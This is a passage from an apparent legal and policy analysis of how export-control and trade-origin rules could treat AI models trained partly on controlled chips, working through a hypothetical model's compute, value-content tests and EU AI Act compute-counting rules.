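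Under this exclusion, a model could stop being controlled without any change to its weights. Suppose a company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If another developer then published a much stronger model, and officials estimated that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, the first company's weights would no longer be controlled. A product's country of origin, by contrast, does not change when a competitor releases something better. The exclusion still makes sense as a security measure, because restricting the older model would inconvenience its owner and stop hardly anyone from obtaining the same capabilities.

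There would have been no single correct estimate of the operations needed to reach a given level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. An efficient laboratory might need half as many operations as its rival. An exporter classifying its own model would also have had an interest in a high estimate, because that would have raised the threshold.

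### Would one controlled chip have been enough?

Section 734.9(l) set no minimum number of controlled chips or share of the work. Read literally, it would have covered a model over the size threshold if one listed chip had helped produce the weights, because the rule applied to a major component as well as to a complete plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security supported this reading when it wrote that the listed chips, servers and other equipment would count as major components. It classified them by type, regardless of how many controlled chips a cluster contained.

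A developer's lawyer would reply that a major component has to be essential. If only one chip in a cluster of 10,000 was controlled, the developer could switch it off and finish training a few minutes later than planned, so it would be strange to call that chip essential to production. On this reading, an official would have to consider what the controlled chips contributed together and whether the developer could reasonably have trained the model without them.

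The lawyer has the better argument about the word "essential", but the bureau's classification would probably have prevailed in practice, because agencies usually interpret their own regulations broadly at first. A developer who relied on the narrower reading would have risked penalties, so the safe course would have been to treat a single controlled chip as sufficient.

A listed chip would count only if it helped produce the model's weights. One that sat unused in the same building, or ran only payroll software, would not. This is more lenient than the EU's treatment of Russian crude that mixes with other oil in a refinery's tank. Computing jobs are easier to separate than oil because a scheduler can record which chips ran which job.

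The size test and the equipment test combined oddly. All training operations counted towards 10^26, whatever chips they ran on, but any use of controlled chips could satisfy the equipment test. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, all on controlled chips, would have been outside the rule. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations might have been inside it even if a single controlled chip did only a millionth of them, although the first model used about 800,000 times as much controlled computing.

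### Applying the rule to the hypothetical model

The hypothetical model is much too small for section 734.9(l). Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the final fine-tune together took 9.01 × 10^24 operations, about 9% of the threshold. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 10%, and adding experiments and failed runs brings it to 14%. The bureau would have had no jurisdiction over the model under this rule, even though its developer did all the reinforcement learning on controlled chips.

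Larger versions of the same model show what is uncertain. In the table, every stage grows by the same factor and stays in the same country on the same kind of chips. The totals exclude experiments and failed runs.

| Version | Operations without synthetic data | Operations with synthetic data | At or above 10^26? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 9.01 × 10^24 | 1.001 × 10^25 | No |
| Ten times larger | 9.01 × 10^25 | 1.001 × 10^26 | Only if synthetic data count |
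| Twenty times larger | 1.802 × 10^26 | 2.002 × 10^26 | Yes |

Whether the version that is ten times larger passes the threshold depends on whether synthetic data generation counts. It passes by 0.1% if synthetic data generation is included and misses by almost 10% otherwise.

The version that is twenty times larger meets the size test either way, so the outcome depends on the chips. The developer pretrains it in country A with 1.4 × 10^26 operations on uncontrolled chips. The base model is large enough for entry 4E091, but no listed equipment produced it, so section 734.9(l) does not apply. The developer then trains it further in country C on controlled chips. If those chips are subject to the EAR, the section covers the new weights but not any copy of the base model left in country A.

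The final fine-tune in country D, on uncontrolled chips, does not take the model outside the rule. A note to section 734.9(l), as AGORA reproduces it, extended the entry to foreign-made items modified by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques after training. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that using unlisted equipment for the later work would not change the model's legal position. Under the substantial transformation test, by contrast, a developer in D could at least argue for a new origin.

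Now suppose the developer moves reinforcement learning to uncontrolled chips but keeps using controlled chips in country B for synthetic data, experiments and failed runs, and this work grows to twenty times its original size, or 10^26 operations. The controlled chips would have contributed a dataset and some lessons, but other chips would have produced all the weights, so on the most natural reading of "produced by", section 734.9(l) would not cover the model.

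The bureau could have contested this by pointing to the definition of a major component, which includes testing equipment. That argument would be plausible if the developer used the controlled chips to test the finished model. It is harder to apply to experiments on other, smaller models, and harder still to the synthetic data, which are an input. So a developer could have done a great deal of the computing on controlled chips without bringing the model under the rule, as long as it didn't use them for even a brief final training run.

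### How the rule ended

Developers never had to apply section 734.9(l) in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were to take effect, the bureau announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. It promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

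The formal notice took eighteen months, during which the framework remained in the regulations but the government declined to enforce it. Companies had to decide how much of it to follow. The law firm Pillsbury reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission was legally a rule. Older restrictions continued to apply. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

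The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the rescission formal on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed entry 4E091 but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for chips. Section 734.9(l) applied only to items in entry 4E091, so it now covers nothing. American law therefore still covers chips based on the machines used to make them and the technology behind those machines, but it no longer has a general rule that extends this coverage to models made with the chips.

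### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted particular models without using the direct product method. It sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, links the letter to press reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and gained access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

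Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 restricted. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks of the original letter.

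The legal basis was disputed. The department relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that provision to require licences for every foreign person. The firm also pointed out that the department had treated remote use of a model as an export, although the bureau had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

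The government based the letter on what Mythos and Fable could do, not on the chips used to train them. It would have been just as concerned about an equally capable model trained on uncontrolled chips. Controlling models by capability is the main alternative to a taint rule. It spares officials from reconstructing how a developer trained a model, but requires them to measure dangerous capabilities, which they may discover only after the model is released.

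A letter of this kind does not make direct product rules unnecessary, because the military-intelligence provision applies only to items subject to the EAR. A closed model trained abroad by a foreign company would need some other connection to American law, which section 734.9(l) was designed to supply.

### The rule on renting chips

The November 2026 rule targets remote access to advanced chips. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could still rent them in a data center in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence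 Technology* (2026), the new rule aligns the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. A data center that starts serving such a company after receiving the chips may also need a licence. Centers already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

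"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across several linked ones. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million is the combined TPP of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or of 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, the level at which any chip enters the bureau's highest category. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

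The threshold limits how much capacity a company may use at once, but not how many operations it may perform over time. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If training sustains 40% of that, the company gets about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. At this rate, the hypothetical model's reinforcement learning would take 77 days, and all the work its developer did on controlled chips would take nine months. Training with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. So the rule is a serious obstacle to training the largest models on rented chips, but given enough time, a company from an embargoed country could make the hypothetical model without its data centers needing a licence under this provision.

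A company could also divide its work between centers in countries B and C. If the centers are not linked, each has its own threshold, and the company could generate synthetic data in one while training in the other. Sending a finished dataset from B to C would probably not make the two centers a unified whole, but continuously sharing a training run between them probably would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the new restrictions are meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. But the controlled items Morrison Foerster lists are chips, computers and associated software and technology, not model weights. If a data center in Malaysia unlawfully rents out thousands of chips, the violation concerns the chips, and the remote-access control does not separately restrict a model trained on them. If a Malaysian developer trains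 a model on those chips for its own business and later sells the weights to a Chinese company, the control does not cover the sale.

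## Value content and de minimis thresholds

A direct product rule can cover an item because of one essential machine, however little that machine contributed. Value tests instead compare the value of certain inputs with the value of the finished product and set a limit on the ratio. Trade agreements and export-control laws both use such tests. Export-control laws use them to exempt foreign products that contain only a little restricted content. The share below which the law ignores a restricted input is the de minimis threshold.

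### How trade agreements calculate value content

Regional value content (RVC) is the percentage of a product's value that counts as coming from the member countries of a trade agreement. American agreements commonly use three methods to calculate it, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Rules of Origin and Origin Procedures*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), reproduces the Trans-Pacific Partnership's formula for each method. Two of the three also appear in the UK government's *UK-New Zealand Free Trade Agreement*.

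- **Build-down:** RVC = (V − VNM) ÷ V × 100
- **Build-up:** RVC = VOM ÷ V × 100
- **Net cost:** RVC = (NC − VNM) ÷ NC × 100

V is the value of the good, normally based on the producer's selling price. VNM is the value of the non-originating materials, which do not qualify as products of the member countries. VOM is the value of the originating materials, which do qualify. NC is net cost, which Global Affairs Canada defines as total cost minus the costs of marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping, packing, and interest above a set rate.

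The Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020) include an example of an office chair made with $30 of originating materials, $40 of non-originating materials, and $30 of other production costs and overheads. (CUSMA is Canada's name for its agreement with the United States and Mexico, which Americans call USMCA.) Subtracting $12 of marketing, royalties, shipping and excess interest from the $100 total leaves a net cost of $88. The regional value content is (88 − 40) ÷ 88, or 54.5%, so the chair meets a 50% requirement.

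If the chair sells for $110, build-down gives 63.6% and build-up gives 27.3%. Build-down counts everything except the foreign materials as regional, including wages and profit, while build-up in this basic form counts only the originating materials. Agreements that offer both therefore usually set a lower threshold for build-up.

Build-down also depends on the price. If the producer charged $160 for the same chair, its regional content would rise to 75% without any change in the factory. Net cost leaves out profit, so the higher price would not affect it. USMCA normally lets traders choose between the two methods, though for some products it requires net cost. If customs officials decide that a trader's build-down figures need adjusting, the trader has 30 days to switch to net cost. A trader who fails on net cost cannot switch to build-down.

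The Trans-Pacific Partnership has a fourth formula, the focused value method. It works like build-down but subtracts only the non-originating materials that the product's rule specifies. If the rule for chairs listed only foam, and the $110 chair contained $5 of imported foam, the result would be 95.5%, regardless of the other parts' cost or origin. A value test for tainted models would similarly single out controlled chips and ignore the origin of everything else.

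### Thresholds and allowances in USMCA

USMCA requires 60% regional content for flat-screen televisions, 40% for television parts and 75% for cars. The United States wants stricter rules for industrial goods, as Mexico Business News' *United States Targets Tighter Rules of Origin Under USMCA* reports.

Cars must also pass a wage test, which requires workers who earn more than $16 an hour to make 40–45% of a vehicle's content, according to the Congressional Research Service. The test depends on how the content was made as well as where. A limit on the share of a model's value produced on controlled chips would work the same way.

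Under the agreement's de minimis allowance, a good can still qualify if the non-originating materials that failed to make the required change of tariff heading are worth no more than 10% of its transaction value or total cost, according to the law firm White & Case (2019). The limit under NAFTA, the previous agreement, was 7%, according to the National Law Review's *USMCA Rules of Origin* (2020). If the $110 chair had $8 of imported fittings that failed to change heading, they would make up 7.3% of its price, so the chair would qualify now but would not have qualified under NAFTA.

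A similar 10% allowance covers goods sold together as a set. In the Government of Canada's examples, trousers with a foreign belt worth 8% of the set qualify, but a shirt with a foreign tie worth about 13% does not.

### The US export-control test

The Export Administration Regulations apply a de minimis test to foreign products that contain American parts. If the controlled American content is above the limit, the whole product is subject to the regulations, including the parts that have nothing to do with the United States. The details are in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS being the Bureau of Industry and Security. The formula is simple:

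Controlled US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign product × 100

There are three limits, in section 734.4:

- **25%** for exports to most countries.
- **10%** for exports to the most heavily restricted countries, such as Cuba and Iran.
- **Zero** for certain combinations of item and destination, where any amount is enough.

A share exactly at the 25% or 10% limit passes. To work out the share, an exporter classifies each American part and counts only those that would require a licence if sent on their own to the destination country. The exporter values these parts at the fair market price where the factory is, and the finished product at the fair market price where the company sells it.

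The amount of "controlled content" in a product can depend on the buyer's country. For example, a German laboratory instrument worth $200,000 might contain an American sensor worth $30,000 that needs a licence for the buyer's country, and $40,000 of ordinary American parts that do not. The controlled share is 15%, so the instrument is outside the regulations under this test. If the buyer were in Cuba, where nearly all American goods need a licence, both amounts would count and the share would be 35%, above the 10% limit.

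The calculation excludes restrictions on particular customers and uses. The sensor would not count if it needed no licence for the first buyer's country in general, even if that buyer were on an American blacklist.

The zero limit applies to some foreign-made high-performance computers that contain controlled American semiconductors, and to foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology. It also covers certain chipmaking machines that contain a listed American integrated circuit and are going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, with some exceptions. Similar rules apply to military parts. In these cases the government has decided that the price of the American component is a poor measure of its importance.

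### Content has to go into the product

American content counts as incorporated only if it is essential to the functioning of the foreign equipment, customarily included in its sale and exported with it. The instrument's sensor meets all three conditions. A chip used to train a model fails at least the third, because it stays in the data center when the developer sends the weights abroad.

The test also covers American goods in foreign goods, American software in foreign software, American technology mixed with foreign technology, and software supplied with a physical product. It has no category for American hardware incorporated into foreign software or technology. BIS even excludes technology and source code used to design or produce a foreign product, though these are arguably closer to the finished product than a chip is to a model's weights.

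Under the existing American test, a model has zero controlled content however many controlled chips its developer used. This helps explain why the bureau needed a direct product rule when it tried to control foreign models in 2025. A government that wanted a value test to count training hardware would have to redefine content to include the value of the machines used to make a product.

### China's 0.1% rule

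China announced a much lower threshold on October 9, 2025. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* would require a company outside mainland China to get a Chinese permit to export certain foreign-made items to a third country if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of an item's value. The items were mainly permanent magnets, parts and modules containing them, and sputtering targets, which manufacturers use to deposit thin films of metal.

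For a motor module worth $500, the limit would have been 50 cents of the listed rare earths, while the American 25% limit would allow $125 of controlled content. A few grams of dysprosium can be essential to a magnet and still cost very little, so a threshold of 10 or 25% would have exempted most of the products China wanted to control.

The notice required suppliers to pass on a declaration stating the percentage of controlled rare earths in each item. A buyer who built the item into another product would have used that figure to work out whether the new product also exceeded 0.1%. Exports to military users would generally have been refused. Applications connected with advanced chips, or with research on AI with potential military uses, would have been decided case by case.

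A separate clause, with no minimum value, covered listed items made abroad from Chinese rare earths with Chinese technology for mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling. MOFCOM thus used a percentage for materials inside a product and a direct product rule for the technology used to make it. A chip used in training resembles the technology more than the materials, so the 0.1% clause would not have covered it either, had the same wording been applied to chips.

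Both clauses were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended the notice for a year on November 7, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On November 9, 2026, the government extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* (2025). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as part of a wider suspension of trade measures during talks with Washington. The 0.1% rule has therefore never taken effect, and nobody knows how well companies could have traced such small amounts. The rule has not been repealed and could start in January.

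### The hypothetical model's controlled share

Suppose the hypothetical model cost $100 million to develop. These figures are invented, like the model's compute:

| Cost | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Rental of controlled chips | 12 |
| Other computing | 28 |
| Staff | 45 |
| Data and other costs | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** |

The $12 million pays for synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, and the $28 million pays for pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Both rates are about $4 million per 10^24 operations. The total excludes experiments and failed runs, which would add $16 million of controlled-chip rental at the same rate.

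The next table assumes that a government has redefined content so that chip rental can count, except in the last row, which uses the existing American definition.

| Controlled value | Divided by | Share | 25% limit | 10% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Rental, $12 million | Development cost, $100 million | 12% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rental, $12 million | All computing, $40 million | 30% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
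| Rental with experiments, $28 million | Development cost with experiments, $116 million | 24.1% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rental, $12 million | Market value, $1 billion | 1.2% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Incorporated content, $0 | Any positive value | 0% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The simplest calculation gives 12%, which is below a 25% limit but above a 10% one. A developer who could choose the denominator would use market value, and American law does divide by the product's fair market price. For software, BIS allows the exporter to add estimated future sales to the orders already received. If the developer expects to sell $1 billion in licences for the weights, the controlled share falls to 1.2%.

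With $12 million of controlled rental, the model would stay within a 25% limit if its market value were at least $48 million, and within a 10% limit if it were at least $120 million. To fall below a 0.1% limit drafted like China's, it would have to be worth more than $12 billion. A large developer might well claim that its best model is worth that much.

Development cost is a better denominator than market value for a taint rule. The ratio is then spending on controlled chips divided by spending on the whole project, so it does not fall when the model sells well. Market value makes more sense for the German instrument, whose price is probably related to the cost of its parts, whereas most of a successful model's market value may be profit.

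The numerator is open to argument too. A rental payment covers the chips, but also servers, networking, electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit. If the chips account for half the payment, a developer could argue that the model contains $6 million of controlled value, or 6% of its cost, and so falls below the 10% limit. An official would reply that the developer bought computing from a controlled chip, and that the electricity would have been useless without it. Regulators would have to specify whether the whole payment counts or only the chips' share.

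About $4 million of the controlled rental went into generating synthetic data. If the developer had instead bought the dataset from another company for $4 million, its own controlled rental would have been $8 million and its data costs $4 million higher. The model would then have passed a 10% limit, unless the rule required officials to count the controlled rental included in the dataset's price.

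### What real models cost

Published estimates suggest that the invented budget's broad proportions are plausible, though its controlled share is low because most of the computing ran on uncontrolled chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates the development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, AI chips for 23–32%, other server components for 15–22%, networking for 9–13% and energy for 2–6%. These models are now old, and the balance between staff and computing costs may have changed considerably since.

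The estimates make the 25% limit hard to borrow. If all the AI chips had been controlled, a model with a 23% chip share would have passed and one with a 32% share would have failed, even though both developers would have trained entirely on controlled chips. If the rule had also counted servers and networking, hardware would have made up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost, and every model would have failed.

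Developers' own figures often cover much less. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost of the Chinese company's V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Under this definition, chip rental makes up the entire cost. Adding salaries would reduce its share, even though the chips and the training run would be the same.

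Experiments can be a larger cost than in the hypothetical model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. A value test would need a rule for dividing such spending among several models, and some of it may have contributed to all of them.

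The Government of Canada's regulations let a producer allocate its total costs among its products by a reasonable method, and research carried out in a member country stays in the net cost. A chair factory can divide its overheads by the number of chairs it makes, but an AI laboratory has no obvious way to decide how much of a failed experiment's cost to assign to each of its next three models.

### Why value is a weak measure for a model

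Value tests have advantages. Companies already keep accounts, auditors know how to check them, and money is the only common unit in which officials can add up chips, salaries and data. These advantages are enough for most manufactured goods, because each unit uses up its own materials and competing sellers provide a market price, but AI models lack both features.

**Copies cost almost nothing.** Each office chair needs its own foam, but a developer spends $12 million renting controlled chips once and can then copy the weights repeatedly. If it sells 200 licences at $5 million each, the rental spread evenly comes to $60,000 per copy, or 1.2% of the price. If an official assigned all of it to the first copy, the controlled content would be worth more than twice as much as the product. Using total expected sales avoids this result but makes the outcome depend on a forecast. If the developer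 sells only 20 licences, total sales fall to $100 million and the controlled share rises to 12%. BIS lets exporters rely on projected values only while these remain consistent with their documentation, so a model that sold badly could go from below a 10% limit to above it.

Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell only access over the internet. Revenue from access also pays for the chips that run the models, customer support and the brand, so it does not show what the weights alone are worth.

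Related companies can set their own prices. A developer might rent controlled chips from its parent company at half the market rate, which would reduce the $12 million to $6 million. American law requires them to use the price an unrelated customer would pay. This should work fairly well for chips, because cloud companies publish rental prices, but it works badly for weights. If the developer sells its model to a foreign subsidiary for $1 billion, there may be no comparable sale to check the price against. BIS then permits other reliable methods, including production costs, but using the $100 million development cost would raise the controlled share from 1.2% to 12%.

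A model's controlled share can change with computing prices and salaries even if the model is trained in the same way. If all computing became half as expensive, the project's total cost would fall from $100 million to $80 million and its controlled rental from $12 million to $6 million. The controlled share would then fall from 12% to 7.5%, below a 10% limit. A shortage of controlled chips would have the opposite effect. The developer could also bring the original share down to 10% by paying its staff another $20 million, without making the model any less dependent on controlled chips.

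Some developers give their models' weights away. A free model has no sales revenue, so a test based on revenue would require dividing by zero. American law mostly avoids the problem because published software is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations. A new rule that covered open models would have to use development cost or an estimated sale price. Neither would be a good measure of a model's importance, since a free model can be as capable as an expensive one.

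A government could remove some of these problems by setting the same price for every operation and leaving out salaries and data. Controlled chips would then account for 30% of the hypothetical model's value. Because the price cancels out, this figure is only the share of counted operations that ran on controlled chips.

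## Measuring the share of training done on controlled chips

The compute share is the training compute done on controlled chips, divided by all the training compute that a rule counts:

Compute share = operations on controlled chips ÷ all operations counted × 100

This fraction contains no prices, so unlike a value share, it stays the same when salaries rise or a model sells well. But a rule still has to define which operations count. Three reasonable definitions give very different shares for the hypothetical model. In the table and below, a unit is 10^24 operations.

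| What counts | Controlled (units) | Total (units) | Share | 25% limit | One-third limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Runs that update the final weights | 2.0 | 9.01 | 22% | Below | Below |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 3.0 | 10.01 | 30% | Above | Below |
| The same, plus experiments and failed runs | 7.0 | 14.01 | 50% | Above | Above |

The developer did the same work in all three rows. With a 25% limit, the model is tainted unless synthetic data is left out. With a one-third limit, it is tainted only if experiments count.

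### Which operations to count

Even the first definition is somewhat loose, because it counts computation that does not itself change the weights, such as generating attempts at a task in reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) estimates that generation takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), compared with 6 for ordinary training. If the developer in country C generated nine attempts for every one it trained on, generation took 1.5 of the 2.0 units. A rule that counted only the updates would give a share of 0.5/7.51, or 7%.

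*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement-learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model, and running the reward model that scores the attempts. A rule that measures the share of training done on controlled chips should specify which of these it counts, especially as a developer could run them on different chips. Counting only the updates would be too narrow, because they depend on the attempts.

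Generating synthetic data resembles generating attempts during reinforcement learning. In both cases a model produces text, the developer discards the poor results, and training on the rest changes the weights. The main difference is timing, so it would be odd to count the computation used for one and not the other. Counting it for synthetic data is difficult in practice, however, because a company that buys or downloads a dataset may not know which chips produced it.

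Including experiments and failed runs is harder to justify. Controlled chips used for testing do help, since a small test that shows which settings work can save a developer months. But the benefit reaches the model through what the staff learned, which they may apply to many models. If the developer spreads the 4.0 units of experiments evenly over three models, the hypothetical model's share is 38%. Over ten models, it is 33%, just under the one-third limit.

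A rule also needs a date for deciding whether a chip is controlled. If country A's chips joined the controlled list halfway through pretraining, and the rule counted only their use after that, 3.5 more units would count as controlled and the share, including synthetic data, would rise from 30% to 65%. If the rule used the chips' status on the day of sale, either all or none of the pretraining might count.

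### Precision, chip-hours and errors

Chips can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they usually run faster with fewer bits. The US measure of chip performance, TPP, adjusts for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits. If the hypothetical developer used 8 bits on controlled chips and 16 bits on the others, the same weighting would reduce its 30% compute share to 18%.

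Counting every operation equally is better for measuring this share. Training a given model on a given dataset takes about the same number of operations at either precision, so the share reflects the work done. If operations were weighted by bits, a developer could halve its measured controlled compute by changing the precision setting.

Chip-hours are easier to record than operations, but counting them overstates the contribution of slower chips. If the uncontrolled chips sustain 10^14 operations per second and the controlled ones 4 × 10^14, the hypothetical model takes 19.5 million uncontrolled chip-hours and 2.1 million controlled ones. The controlled chips then account for less than 10% of the chip-hours, although they did 30% of the operations.

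The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for converting chip use into operations:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve). An official can look up H, but U depends on the software and the task. If pretraining ran at 40% utilisation and the work on controlled chips at 20%, an official who assumed equal utilisation would calculate a controlled share of 46% instead of the correct 30%.

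Developers can also estimate the number of operations from the model's design. For many language models, the European Commission gives the approximation 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so P should count only the active ones. With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pretraining. Counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times as many.

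The European Commission's guidelines let providers use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30%. That tolerance works for a threshold that most models are far from, but not for a share close to its limit. If the hypothetical model's controlled compute were 30% lower than estimated and the rest 30% higher, its share would be 19%, and with the errors reversed it would be 44%. Errors in the same direction would largely cancel out, so a rule should at least require the same method for both kinds of chips.

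### How the European Commission counts

The guidelines explain how to apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that could pose "systemic risk". Its provider then has extra duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission uses cumulative training compute to decide whether a model has crossed this threshold. The act's introductory text describes this as compute for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

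Synthetic data counts if it is not publicly accessible, including the data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the training of any other model whose weights it merged into the new one or used as a starting point. Providers may leave out:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data;
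- evaluations and other diagnostic work that does not improve the model;
- research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans";
- the training of parent models used in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- calculations repeated to save memory.

For the hypothetical model, these rules exclude ordinary experiments and give a share of 30%. A failed run can still count if part of it is used in the final model. For example, merging in the weights from one unit of failed training on controlled chips would raise the share to 4.0/11.01, or 36%, which is above the one-third limit.

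Two of the exclusions would cause problems in a taint rule. If the developer published the synthetic dataset it made in country B, the share would drop from 30% to 22%, though the model would be identical. The developer could also train a large reward model on controlled chips without adding to the count. The European Commission had a sensible reason for excluding public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason is much weaker when the developer generated the data itself.

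With private synthetic data, the hypothetical model's total is 1.001 × 10^25 operations, 0.1% over the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission asks for notifications to two significant figures, so the provider would report 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't show the excess. The threshold marks roughly where officials should start paying attention, and the Commission accepts arguments that a model above it is not among the most advanced.

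### The European one-third test

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". It then takes on a provider's duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, but for ordinary models those duties cover only the modification.

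The European Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It expected a modification at the one-third threshold to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly, but it cited no experiment showing that significant changes begin there. It also acknowledged that few modifications were that large at the time and called the test "primarily forward-looking". The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the figure and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

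A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 if it does not. Suppose a separate company in country C did the hypothetical model's reinforcement learning. It used 2.0 units of compute, which is 29% of the base model's 7.0, so it would not become a provider. If it could not establish the base model's compute, the threshold would be 0.033 units, and the company would exceed it by a factor of about 60.

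Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, so the guidelines do not bind providers. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

### The American 25% allowances

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a 25% figure in two places. One was an allowance for validated end users, data-center companies that the US government had approved to receive large numbers of advanced chips. These companies generally could not train a model covered by entry 4E091 in a country that was not on a trusted list, or for a customer based in one. They could fine-tune such a model, however, if this took "no more than 25 percent of the training operations of the original AI model", in the text reproduced by AGORA.

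In the twenty-times-larger version of the hypothetical model, reinforcement learning would use 40 units on a base model of 140. That share, 29%, is above the American allowance but below the European threshold of one-third.

Under the second allowance, BIS exempted a model derived from a published one unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The drafting was poor. The explanation published with the rule gave 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25. The reference amount was the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry had two notes with that number. One defined operations in general, and the other referred to the compute needed to match the best published model.

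A technical note also set a rule for synthetic data, which the entry's general definition did not address. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. BIS prohibited counting any training operation twice.

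For the hypothetical model, whether the 1.0 units of data generation on controlled chips count depends on how the developer used the dataset. Reinforcement learning accounts for 22% of the operations that updated the weights, so if its problems came from the dataset, the 10% condition is met and the data generation counts. If the developer used the dataset only in the final fine-tuning, which accounts for 0.1% of those operations, the data generation does not count.

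Both allowances lost their purpose when the bureau removed entry 4E091, but they remain useful as drafting examples.

### California's cumulative count

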